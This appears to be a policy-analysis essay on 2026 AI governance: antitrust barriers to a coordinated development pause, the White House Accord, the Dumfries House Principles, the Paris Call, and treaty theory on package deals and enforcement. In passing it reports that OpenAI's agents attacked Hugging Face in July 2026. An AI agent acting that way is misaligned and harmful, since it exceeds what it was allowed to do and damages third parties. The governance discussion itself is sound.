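In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US competition law might prevent it. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a pact to pause as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

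US courts condemn an outright agreement to restrict output without considering whether it had benefits. They examine less direct restraints more closely, but weigh only competitive benefits, such as lower prices and better products. A lower risk of disaster is hard to fit into that analysis, as the National Society of Professional Engineers' 1978 defeat in the Supreme Court showed.

Antitrust authorities have acted before against companies that agreed to slow technology, though in those cases the slowdown harmed the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be delaying a product to make it safer, which is a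 good moral distinction but doesn't by itself exempt them from antitrust law.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research. Courts must weigh the benefits of a research venture that falls under the act, and ventures that notify the government face lower damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing. Two developers could study a safety technique together under the act, but it generally does not cover a promise to restrict their other research, which pacing would require.

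Exchanging technical warnings carries less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which US authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By the same reasoning, developers could probably tell one another about a way around their models' safeguards. The statement does not settle whether they could agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

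Rival firms may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, because US courts protect joint appeals to government even when the result would limit competition. This gives Amodei's November proposal an advantage over a private pact.

### The waiver the companies wanted

Amodei wrote in September that the government should mediate discussions between laboratories, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Los Angeles Times (2026) version of Huamani's report also quotes Altman, who welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

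Later accounts describe a larger request. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that the waiver would let laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. These requests differ a good deal in what they would allow, since permission to talk about safety would not protect companies that went on to agree on a release date.

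Current and former officials were mostly unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

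The companies could ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. In a favourable letter, the department would say that it did not intend to sue, but consumers and state governments still could. The legal question remained open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

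### The lawsuit against four developers

Four subscribers to AI services had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They cite as evidence Amodei's essay, the public replies from the heads of the other companies the same day, and the July statement.

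The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, but they object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint". To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and the public replies are weak evidence of one because nobody named a limit, a date or a model. Since 2007 the US Supreme Court has required such complaints to include facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August, before the alleged pact.

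Even a weak antitrust case can affect what companies do next, because winning plaintiffs in the US recover three times their losses and companies may have to hand over internal messages long before a trial. A cautious lawyer would advise a chief executive not to respond publicly to the next proposal of this kind. A specific promise about pace would also be better evidence for the plaintiffs than the vague promises made so far, so the law discourages the precise wording that would make a promise easy to check.

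### The White House Accord

The White House Accord came eleven days after the lawsuit. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes nearly all of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that ensure models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
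2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The promise on hacking is the most demanding because it concerns a result, while the rest of the accord concerns procedure. OpenAI would have broken the hacking promise in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, if the accord had existed then. The accord names broad areas of danger, but each company decides how to monitor them and how much danger to tolerate. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but writes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

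The White House task force later agreed on deadlines with the developers, according to LaCasse. The internal teams and outside partnerships are due by 31 December 2026, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. The teams are therefore due a month before the controls they are meant to check.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and only these meetings would give rivals a chance to compare practices. Under the four layers, each company checks itself and pays an auditor to check it again. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "police yourselves", which is more accurate than President Trump's description. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner,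 Mills and Curi, 2026).

Those meetings carry some antitrust risk, and the accord does not seem to reduce it. Neither The Tribune nor The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes any clause on competition law. A president's signature cannot suspend the Sherman Act, although it would make a prosecution by his own Justice Department awkward. The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements that give competitors a defence in antitrust cases. The government must first follow set procedures, as it did for medical supplies in 2020, and press accounts of the accord mention none of them. Competitors can usually write technical standards together without breaking the law, but using the meetings to agree on release dates would still expose them to antitrust risk.

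The companies and the president signed a single cautious sentence about future law: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It sets no date and commits no one to support a bill. The companies added that they would carry out the four steps whether or not a law required them. This wording leaves legislation possible but makes it seem less urgent.

Amodei signed the accord 17 days after publishing his proposal, so comparing the two shows what the industry as a whole would accept, even though the accord is not a redraft of his essay.

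| Subject | Amodei's September proposal | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access, who also report incidents | An independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses the company's controls |
| Pace of development | Common limits on unchecked progress | No limit |
| Common standards | Agreed among developers in democratic countries | Discussed at regular meetings |
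| Regulation | Rules for all US frontier companies | "May make sense" later |
| Competition law | A narrow waiver | No clause quoted in the press |

The accord omits the limit on pace, which was the point of the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly circulated the accord's first draft, had implied two weeks earlier that the industry did not need to slow down together. Amodei's preferred text would probably have lost Meta's signature and perhaps the president's. The accord secured both signatures but did not give the companies the assurance Amodei had wanted, that their rivals would slow down too.

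The accord also fits the administration's preference for light regulation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The administration has separately proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the framework when AGORA collected the document in July. The companies received an official welcome for self-regulation, which the next Congress could ignore. The accord does not promise them the framework in return for signing.

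### The Dumfries House Principles

Companies promised less under the Dumfries House Principles and got less in return. LaCasse reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes confidential discussions that the foundation ran after King Charles III brought AI leaders together in September. The king said at the launch that there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the participants have not published earlier drafts, so outsiders can't see what the debate changed.

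The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. They also call for caution with frontier AI, care for the environment, opportunities in work and education, and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. WSOC-TV reports that they refer to "potential existential risks", which is stronger wording than the accord's list of cyber, biological and chemical threats. But IT-Online notes that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone.

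A firm that signs the principles gets some good publicity and an association with a respected host, but no legal certainty, no protection from competition law and no relief from other rules. It can also be fairly sure that signing will not force it to change a product. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to put them into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage and by testing and monitoring systems. The accord partly provides for this through its teams and audits. The burden of the principles probably did not keep Meta and xAI off the reported list of signatories, since both had signed the more demanding accord.

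### Whether firms trade weak duties for freedom from strong ones

Critics accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the industry those rules are supposed to restrain. They say a company might do this by accepting weak duties to avoid strong ones, or by supporting strong duties that its smaller competitors cannot afford to meet.

The second accusation was more common in the autumn of 2026. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while also asking for an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse". The American Conservative argues that only established companies could bear the burden of pacing rules, and reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion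 over five years to be an evaluator. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some smaller technology companies also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

A $10 million audit equals half the revenue of a firm that brings in $20 million, but only 0.1% for a firm that brings in $10 billion. Lawmakers can avoid most of this burden on small firms by applying costly duties only to the largest developers, as California does, or to the most capable models, as the safety chapter of the European code does. An antitrust exemption for agreements on the pace of AI development would be harder to design without harming competition. Companies could use it to protect their lead, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was for safety or profit.

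The first strategy fits the White House Accord better. Suppose a strict law would cost a company 20 and give the public protection worth 30, while a voluntary text would cost the company 1 and give the public 2. Without the text, the law has a 30% chance of passing, so the company expects to pay 6 and the public expects protection worth 9. If the text lowers the law's chances to 20%, the company's expected cost falls to 4.8 and the public's expected protection falls to 7.6. If the law's chances stay at 30%, the company expects to pay 6.7 and the public expects 10.4. With these numbers, the voluntary text leaves the public worse off if it lowers the law's chances below 25%.

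There is little evidence that the accord has reduced the chance of a US law, since Congress was already deadlocked and the president already opposed a bill. Since the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own views on what Congress should regulate. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei's five elements as a minimum and notes that Amodei opposes broadly overriding state laws. A company that wanted only to escape regulation might take these positions if it expected Congress to do nothing, because supporting a bill that will not pass creates no obligations, but otherwise it would not. Hiring evaluators before any law requires them is better evidence of sincerity because it costs money now.

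Defenders of the industry's role reply that only the developers know enough to write rules that work. A rule written without their help might require a test that nobody can run, or miss the stage of training at which a danger appears. President Trump made a version of this argument when he said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. The European experts also had to rely on developers' knowledge, as the safety chapter draws heavily on policies developers had already written.

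Developers know more than others about how to test a model, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk the public should accept. The case for deferring to their expertise also weakens as outside evaluators gain access. METR, an outside organisation, reconstructed much of what OpenAI's agents did in July once it could examine the evidence.

A rough test of whether companies were only correcting mistakes is whether edits made at their request left a duty about as protective as before and easier to carry out. The European rule on outside evaluators roughly meets this test, because its exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator addresses a real shortage. Removing the check on datasets looks more like a concession on cost, since the check required only reasonable efforts and a buyer can put a question to a seller. The change on discrimination could be either. Less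 capable models can discriminate too, which is a technical reason to leave discrimination out of rules for the most capable ones, but the change also saved developers work.

In Europe, independent experts wrote the code, companies commented on it, and a binding law backed it. In Washington, a company reportedly circulated the draft accord, and the alternative was no federal rule. Both texts name dangers and call for outside evaluation. The European code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators, while the passages of the accord quoted in the press contain no such duty. Companies supplied much of the technical knowledge in both cases, so their expertise cannot explain the difference. Who wrote the text may explain part of it, but companies in the European negotiations also knew that the law would apply to them even if they refused to sign.

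## How package deals change the strength of obligations

The European code and the White House Accord impose very different obligations on some of the same companies. Scholars of international agreements disagree about whether an agreement's obligations have to become weaker as more parties join. Their dispute grew out of the question of why governments keep most of the treaties they sign, even though they are rarely punished for breaking them.

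### Why high compliance can mean a shallow treaty

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments generally mean to keep their promises. When they fail, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skills, or slow change at home. They therefore need clear rules and help more than penalties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that governments choose what to promise. If they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they already planned to do, they will comply whether or not anyone would punish violations. Their compliance record is then a poor guide to how they would behave under a more demanding treaty.

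Suppose a developer would run eight tests on each new model anyway, and each further test costs it one unit. A rule that requires eight tests has no depth, meaning it doesn't change what the developer does, so the developer complies without any threat. Ignoring a rule that requires twelve tests would save it four units, so it complies only if it expects a penalty of more than four. A rule that requires twenty tests needs an expected penalty of more than twelve. Deeper rules therefore need more enforcement, which is the main claim of Downs and his co-authors.

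Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the rule. It can also change while the rule's wording stays the same. If competition would have pushed the developer down to five tests next year, the eight-test rule would then have a depth of 3. A text that only records current practice may therefore still be worth having, because developers can abandon voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

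In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three scholars argued that a group that starts with the most willing governments and admits others later can end up with deeper cooperation than one that admits everybody at the start. Because the least willing governments join later, they have no say over the first rules.

### Whether more members must mean weaker rules

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, found that the trade-off between how many members an agreement has and how much it requires of them depends on an assumption in earlier models that every member accepts the same duty. If members can accept different duties, including a reluctant member does not weaken the others' duties.

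Suppose three members will accept at most 10, 6 and 2 units of testing, and account for 50%, 30% and 20% of frontier development. An agreement's score is the sum of each member's testing multiplied by its share of development, with outsiders counted as doing no testing. A uniform rule that all three accept can require only 2 units, so it scores 2.0. If the third member stays out, the first two can agree on 6 units, which scores 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. The first member alone scores 10 × 0.5 = 5.0, so each added member lowers the score.

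When the three members have different duties, their combined score is 5.0 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 7.2. The third member now adds 0.4 instead of lowering the others to its level.

This result assumes that a member's willingness to test does not depend on what its rivals do, which is doubtful for competing developers. Suppose no member will do over 4 units more than its least careful rival, whether or not that rival has joined the agreement. The first member alone would then accept only 4 units, for a score of 2.0, and the first two together would score 3.2. All three, with different duties of 6, 6 and 2 units, would score 5.2. Competition lowers every score except that of the uniform rule for all three, but it makes the third member more valuable, because its 2 units allow the others to do more.

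When duties differ between members, each member gains by understating its limit, and developers may move to the member with the lightest duty. If a tenth of all frontier development moved from the first member to the third, the score would fall from 7.2 to 6.4.

### When one developer can cause the whole harm

Multiplying depth by share makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as errors in medical advice. It is misleading when a single unsafe developer can cause a disaster alone, because a developer with 20% of the market may then be as dangerous as one with 50%.

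Suppose each member has one developer, an untested developer has a 10% chance of causing the disaster, and each unit of testing lowers that chance by one percentage point. If the chances are independent, the agreements compare as follows.

| Agreement | Depth times share | Least testing by any developer | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 27.1% |
| Same duty for all three | 2.0 | 2 | 22.1% |
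| Same duty for the first two | 4.8 | 0 | 17.1% |
| First member alone | 5.0 | 0 | 19.0% |
| Different duties for all three | 7.2 | 2 | 11.7% |

An agreement with the first member alone scores slightly higher on depth times share than one with the first two members, but it leaves a higher chance of disaster. Giving members different duties is still best, though the third member now accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining danger. If the others paid it to accept 6 units instead of 2, the depth-times-share score would rise by only 11%, to 8.0, while the chance of disaster would fall by a third, to 7.8%.

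Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, illustrated the extreme case with an island whose residents each build part of a sea wall. The lowest part determines whether the island floods. If AI safety worked like that, only the third column would count, and an agreement that left out any frontier developer would be worth nothing. AI safety probably falls between the two columns beside the third. One developer's agents were enough to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, but careful testing at other developers still reduced the number that could have caused such an attack.

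### The Law of the Sea

Between 1973 and 1982, governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers almost every use of the ocean. Coastal states gained control over fish and minerals out to 200 nautical miles. Naval powers kept the right to pass through straits that wider territorial waters would otherwise have closed. Developing countries gained a share in future mining of the deep seabed, under an international authority. Article 309 forbids reservations unless another article allows them, so a government could not accept the fishing zone and reject the seabed rules.

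Those rules would have made mining companies sell technology to the authority's own mining enterprise, and would have capped production. The United States and three other countries voted against the convention in April 1982. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among the 17 that abstained. The convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect and did not reach that number until November 1993. Almost all of the 60 were from developing countries.

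In July 1994, four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted an agreement that removed the compulsory technology sales and the production caps and gave the main industrial states enough votes to block decisions. Germany, France, Japan, China, Russia and Britain joined within about three years, but the United States still has not joined.

The package deal behind the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea added duties that some governments would probably have refused as separate proposals, including compulsory settlement of many disputes. But its seabed terms delayed the whole convention by more than a decade, and most of them were later dropped. The ban on reservations kept individual states from opting out of those terms, but it did not prevent them from being weakened for all members. The United States still took the parts it liked without joining, as President Reagan announced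 in 1983 that it would follow the convention's rules on navigation.

### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty of 1987 also banned reservations, but it gave its members different duties. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out at first, because substitutes would be expensive.

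In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined the protocol, which they did in 1991 and 1992. The amended treaty acknowledged that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on this help. At the same meeting, industrial countries, which had promised to halve their use of the main chemicals, promised to end it by 2000. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it.

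The Montreal Protocol's package deal delayed cuts in developing countries by ten years, and their use of the chemicals could legally grow in the meantime. In return, the treaty gained members, money and, eventually, a complete phase-out. Members can also vote to tighten the cuts on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds everyone without new ratification. Membership and the depth of obligations increased together, which is consistent with Gilligan's argument.

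The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. This delay was tolerable because ozone loss depends on the total amount released, and a small user adds little to it. The same delay for one frontier AI developer would be much riskier if that developer could cause the whole harm by itself. An AI agreement could more safely copy the protocol's fund, which helps developing countries pay for compliance, than its delay.

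### The World Trade Organization

The Uruguay Round ended in 1994 with a "single undertaking", which required each government to accept nearly all of the agreements to join the World Trade Organization. The package combined older rules on goods with new rules on services and intellectual property and a court-like system for disputes. Before then, many developing countries had declined to sign optional codes.

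Developing countries gained a ten-year phase-out of quotas on their textiles, but many had little choice about accepting the package. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) describes how the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old trade agreement once the new one was in place. A government that refused the package would have lost the access to both markets that the old agreement guaranteed. This was closer to the threat to cut off existing chip sales than to an exchange.

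The single undertaking made obligations broader and deeper on paper, and countries could no longer choose which ones to accept. To compensate, it gave most developing countries five years to adopt the rules on intellectual property and gave the poorest eleven years, which members have since extended to 2034. Some still could not afford to comply. Finger and Schuler (2000) estimated in *Implementation of Uruguay Round Commitments* that meeting three of the agreements could cost a country $150 million, more than some of the poorest countries spent on development in a year.

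Governments began another all-or-nothing round in Doha in 2001 and have never finished it. In 2013 they separately concluded one part, an agreement on customs procedures. Each developing country sorts the duties in that agreement into those it can meet at once, those it needs more time for and those it can meet only with outside help. The same text therefore applies to every country, but on different timetables.

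### Who signed the Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 was a smaller package, in which governments and AI developers made promises in the same document. Accounts differ on who signed it. Government.nl lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada and BetaKit leave out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

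The nine names match the list of people at the meeting. ABC Color, citing the French presidency, reports that President Macron met the leaders of the other eight countries that day. At least one of those countries, Japan, decided not to join the document, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that the country was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach.

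Britain's official account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), says that Prime Minister Burnham joined the call and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. It does not mention a signature, which a government eager to lead on AI safety would probably have announced. The evidence for Sierra Leone shows only that its leader took part. The Dutch government seems to have published the attendance list as the list of signatories, so six is the safer count of signatories. Britain and Sierra Leone could have signed later, because the text stayed open for signature.

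Canada lists ten companies, and Stanciuc also counts ten. The Dutch list differs only in omitting Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The Élysée's version of the text includes the reference to verification that Canada's copy lacks.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Call uses "commit" for some subjects and "recognise" or "acknowledge" for others. Only the commitments can later be broken, because a signatory that recognises the importance of something has done all it promised by signing.

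| Subject | Who | Main verb | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | All | "Committed to establishing" | No date |
| Publication of test results | All | "Agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Safety standards | All | "Commit to ensure strict compliance" | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Capabilities and known risks | Developers | "Commit to disclose" | No deadline or stated audience |
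| Outside evaluation | Developers | "Commit to" support | "Where appropriate", and in line with existing practices |
| Shutdown | Developers | "Commit to implement" | Only operations "within their control" |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "Acknowledge the risk" | No action promised |
| Internal risk management | Developers | "Recognize the importance" | A governance structure to be worked on |
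| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "Recognize the need" | No promise of a law |
| Incident reporting | All | "Committed to" it, then "recognize the value" of improving it | No deadline, recipient or definition |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | "Commit to offer" secure channels | Concerns must have "reasonable grounds" |

The promise on safety standards has the strongest wording, but national authorities decide what it requires. A developer in France already has to follow the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in the United States, where no general federal law sets safety standards for their models, so the promise adds little to their obligations at home. It would become stricter if the federal government adopted such standards.

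Qualifiers weaken the commitment to outside evaluation more than any other commitment. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives evaluators two weeks with a model could comply without giving them any more time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect excellent compliance with such a clause but would learn little from that compliance. The paragraph on national standards calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without these qualifiers, so a critic could hold a developer to that wording instead.

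The shutdown promise is firmer. It covers training and internal use, whereas the Council of Europe's convention mostly excludes research and development. But a developer does not control copies of a model once its weights have been published or stolen. The clause also gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a partial restriction might satisfy it, and it does not specify when a developer must use any of them.

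On incidents, the signatories begin with a commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are weaker. They recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The commitment covers warning signs as well as harm. But a company that waited a month to report an attack could argue that it had kept its commitment, while the European code would require a report within 15 days at most.

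The Call gives companies a little in return. Its first point of agreement is the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, and governments link clearer liability rules to "legal certainty" for companies. Neither side made its promises conditional on the other's, so the Call is a package only in that both sides signed the same document.

### The case for and against the Call

The safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks effective enforcement, and Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared limits on risk. In 2025 CeSIA helped organise an appeal for governments to agree on international "red lines" by the end of 2026, so a text without any was unlikely to satisfy it. The Call's wording supports the complaint, since it gives nobody the power to decide whether a signatory has broken it and sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop. BetaKit also questions how much the promises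 can achieve without the United States and China.

The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to unite AI companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response, ABC Color reports. Sixteen companies had already made commitments in Seoul, so the Call is new mainly in that governments and developers signed together. In Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron says "the start" of frontier AI regulation is under way and he wants other countries to follow Europe. He was also promoting a separate charter to protect children, so it is unclear how much of his remarks referred to the Call.

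Macron has some reason to expect a loose text to attract members later. In 2018 he launched the Paris Call on security in cyberspace, which both governments and companies could sign. The United States joined in 2021, but the text had not become a binding agreement by then.

Britain's next text will be a better test of whether the Paris Call was a start. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with four guardrails. Three cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, and independent checks, which the Call also addresses. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good, which is harder to turn into a duty. The AI Security Institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. If governments adopt those standards, the Call's promise of "strict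 compliance" could become more demanding without a change in wording.

### Whether broader AI texts are weaker

The next table lists grades for eight texts on the three properties that Abbott and colleagues used. The grades are judgements and do not measure depth.

| Text | Signatories | Bindingness | Precision | Third-party application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Low: a statement of shared aims | Low: names dangers but requires no particular test | None: no body reviews conduct |
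| Seoul commitments | 16 firms at first | Low: voluntary | Medium: sets a publication deadline, but firms choose their own limits | Low: outsiders can count the policies but cannot rule on breaches |
| Council of Europe convention | Ten at its opening, including the EU | High once in force, for those that ratify: a treaty | Low: allows "other appropriate measures" for private firms | Low: members review one another's reports |
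| EU code | About two dozen firms | Medium: firms may refuse the code but not the law behind it | High: a standard form and deadlines for reporting incidents | High: the Commission supervises and can impose fines |
| New Delhi declaration | 86 countries and two organisations at launch | Low: its measures are voluntary | Low: mostly takes note of other work | None: no body reviews conduct |
| Call for Control | 22 leaders | Low: a political appeal | Low: leaves the form of the institution open | Low: proposes verification but creates no verifier |
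| White House Accord | Six firms and the US president | Low: only "morally binding" | Medium: four layers of control, but no common risk limit | Low: an auditor assesses controls but cannot impose penalties |
| Paris Call | Six governments and ten firms | Low: political promises | Low to medium: fairly specific on shutdown, loose on evaluation | Low: evaluators test models but do not judge compliance |

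The New Delhi declaration is the broadest text by number of governments, but it makes the fewest demands and is among the weakest. Texts with few signatories can also be weak. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and no court can enforce it. The Paris Call has fewer government signatories than the Call for Control but is only somewhat more precise.

The result changes if breadth is measured by share of frontier development. The EU code, the strongest text in the table, covers more frontier development than the Paris Call, even without Meta and the Chinese developers. Companies had a reason to sign it regardless of its popularity among governments, because the AI Act applied to them in Europe whether or not they signed.

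Larger samples from other fields also fail to show a simple trade-off. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013). Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but those with provisions for monitoring and enforcement did not, and treaties that offered assistance attracted more. Governments choose a treaty's terms partly by guessing who will join, so these patterns do not prove that the terms caused the differences in membership.

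The broad AI declarations are weak mostly because their organisers asked everyone to accept the same terms and offered no benefits that depended on joining. The Montreal Protocol's members paid poorer countries to comply and gave them more time to do it. The World Trade Organization made secure access to markets conditional on membership. No AI declaration backed by more than 20 governments has yet used either method.

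## How a package can be enforced, and how members leave it

If a member of the World Trade Organization loses a case and does not comply, the member that won may withdraw trade benefits from it. The organization cannot force a government to change a tariff, but most governments would rather comply than lose those benefits. An AI agreement would have to work similarly, because no court could make the United States or China shut down a data centre.

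### When it pays to comply

A member keeps an agreement if the immediate gain from cheating is no larger than the loss it expects when the others stop cooperating with it:

*G* ≤ *q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *V*

*G* is the gain from cheating, *q* is the chance that the others detect it, and *V* is what continued cooperation is worth to the member in each period. The weight *d* is how much the member cares about the next period relative to this one. If *d* is 0.7 and each period is a year, a benefit of 1 next year is worth 0.7 today, and the same benefit a year later is worth 0.49. A benefit of 1 every year, starting next year, is worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, today.

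Suppose two states agree on a safety rule. Each would gain 10 by secretly ignoring it, and cooperation on safety is worth 3 a year to each. Even if detection is certain, a state that cheats loses future cooperation worth only 7 today, so both cheat. The same two states also have a trade agreement, under which each would gain 4 by cheating and cooperation is worth 6 a year to each. A state that cheated on trade would lose future cooperation worth 14 today, so the trade agreement holds.

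If a breach of either agreement ends both, a state that cheats on one may as well cheat on the other, since the penalty is the same. It would gain 14 from cheating on both and lose 21 if caught, so it keeps both agreements as long as the chance of detection is at least two in three. Linking the agreements works because the trade agreement had 10 units of deterrence to spare, while the safety rule was short by only 3.

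If trade cooperation is worth only 2 units a year, the trade agreement has less than 1 unit to spare. It would hold on its own, but the linked package fails, so the states lose the trade agreement too.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Value per year | Loss if caught | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 10 | 3 | 7 | Fails |
| Trade alone | 4 | 6 | 14 | Holds |
| Safety and trade linked | 14 | 9 | 21 | Holds |
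| Less valuable trade alone | 4 | 2 | 4.7 | Holds |
| Safety and less valuable trade linked | 14 | 5 | 11.7 | Fails |

The states could avoid that loss by keeping the agreements separate, or by weakening the safety rule until the trade agreement can support it. If they cut the rule to a fifth of its strength, so that cheating on it gains 2 and keeping it is worth 0.6 a year, the package holds by a small margin (6.1 against 6).

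### How one agreement can support another

Economists first applied this reasoning to companies. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) describes rival firms that meet in several markets at once. A firm that undercuts its rivals in one market can expect a price war in all of them, which can help the firms keep prices high. Economists later applied the same reasoning to governments that negotiate with each other on several subjects.

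Governments have used the threat in practice. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002, working paper; final version published 2005) cites a dispute over Europe's banana imports, in which the World Trade Organization allowed Ecuador to retaliate by suspending its intellectual property obligations to the European Union. Ecuador imported too little from Europe for tariffs to do much harm, so it needed to retaliate in another area.

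Limão's model gives less reason for optimism about linkage than the example above. In that example, the threat of retaliation is stronger than the trade agreement needs, because the agreement's terms are fixed. In Limão's model, governments choose how far to cut tariffs, and they may already have cut them as far as the threat of retaliation can sustain. Enforcing a stricter environmental rule then uses some of the deterrence that was keeping tariffs low, so tariffs rise. This is the usual result when the two subjects are unrelated, such as car tariffs and whaling.

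Linkage can strengthen both agreements if a state gains less from cheating on both at once than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. In the failed package above, the two gains from cheating add up to 14 and the loss is 11.7. If one breach made the other less useful, so that a state gained only 11 from cheating on both, the package would hold. Limão finds that this can happen with tariffs and environmental taxes when pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports are not too powerful.

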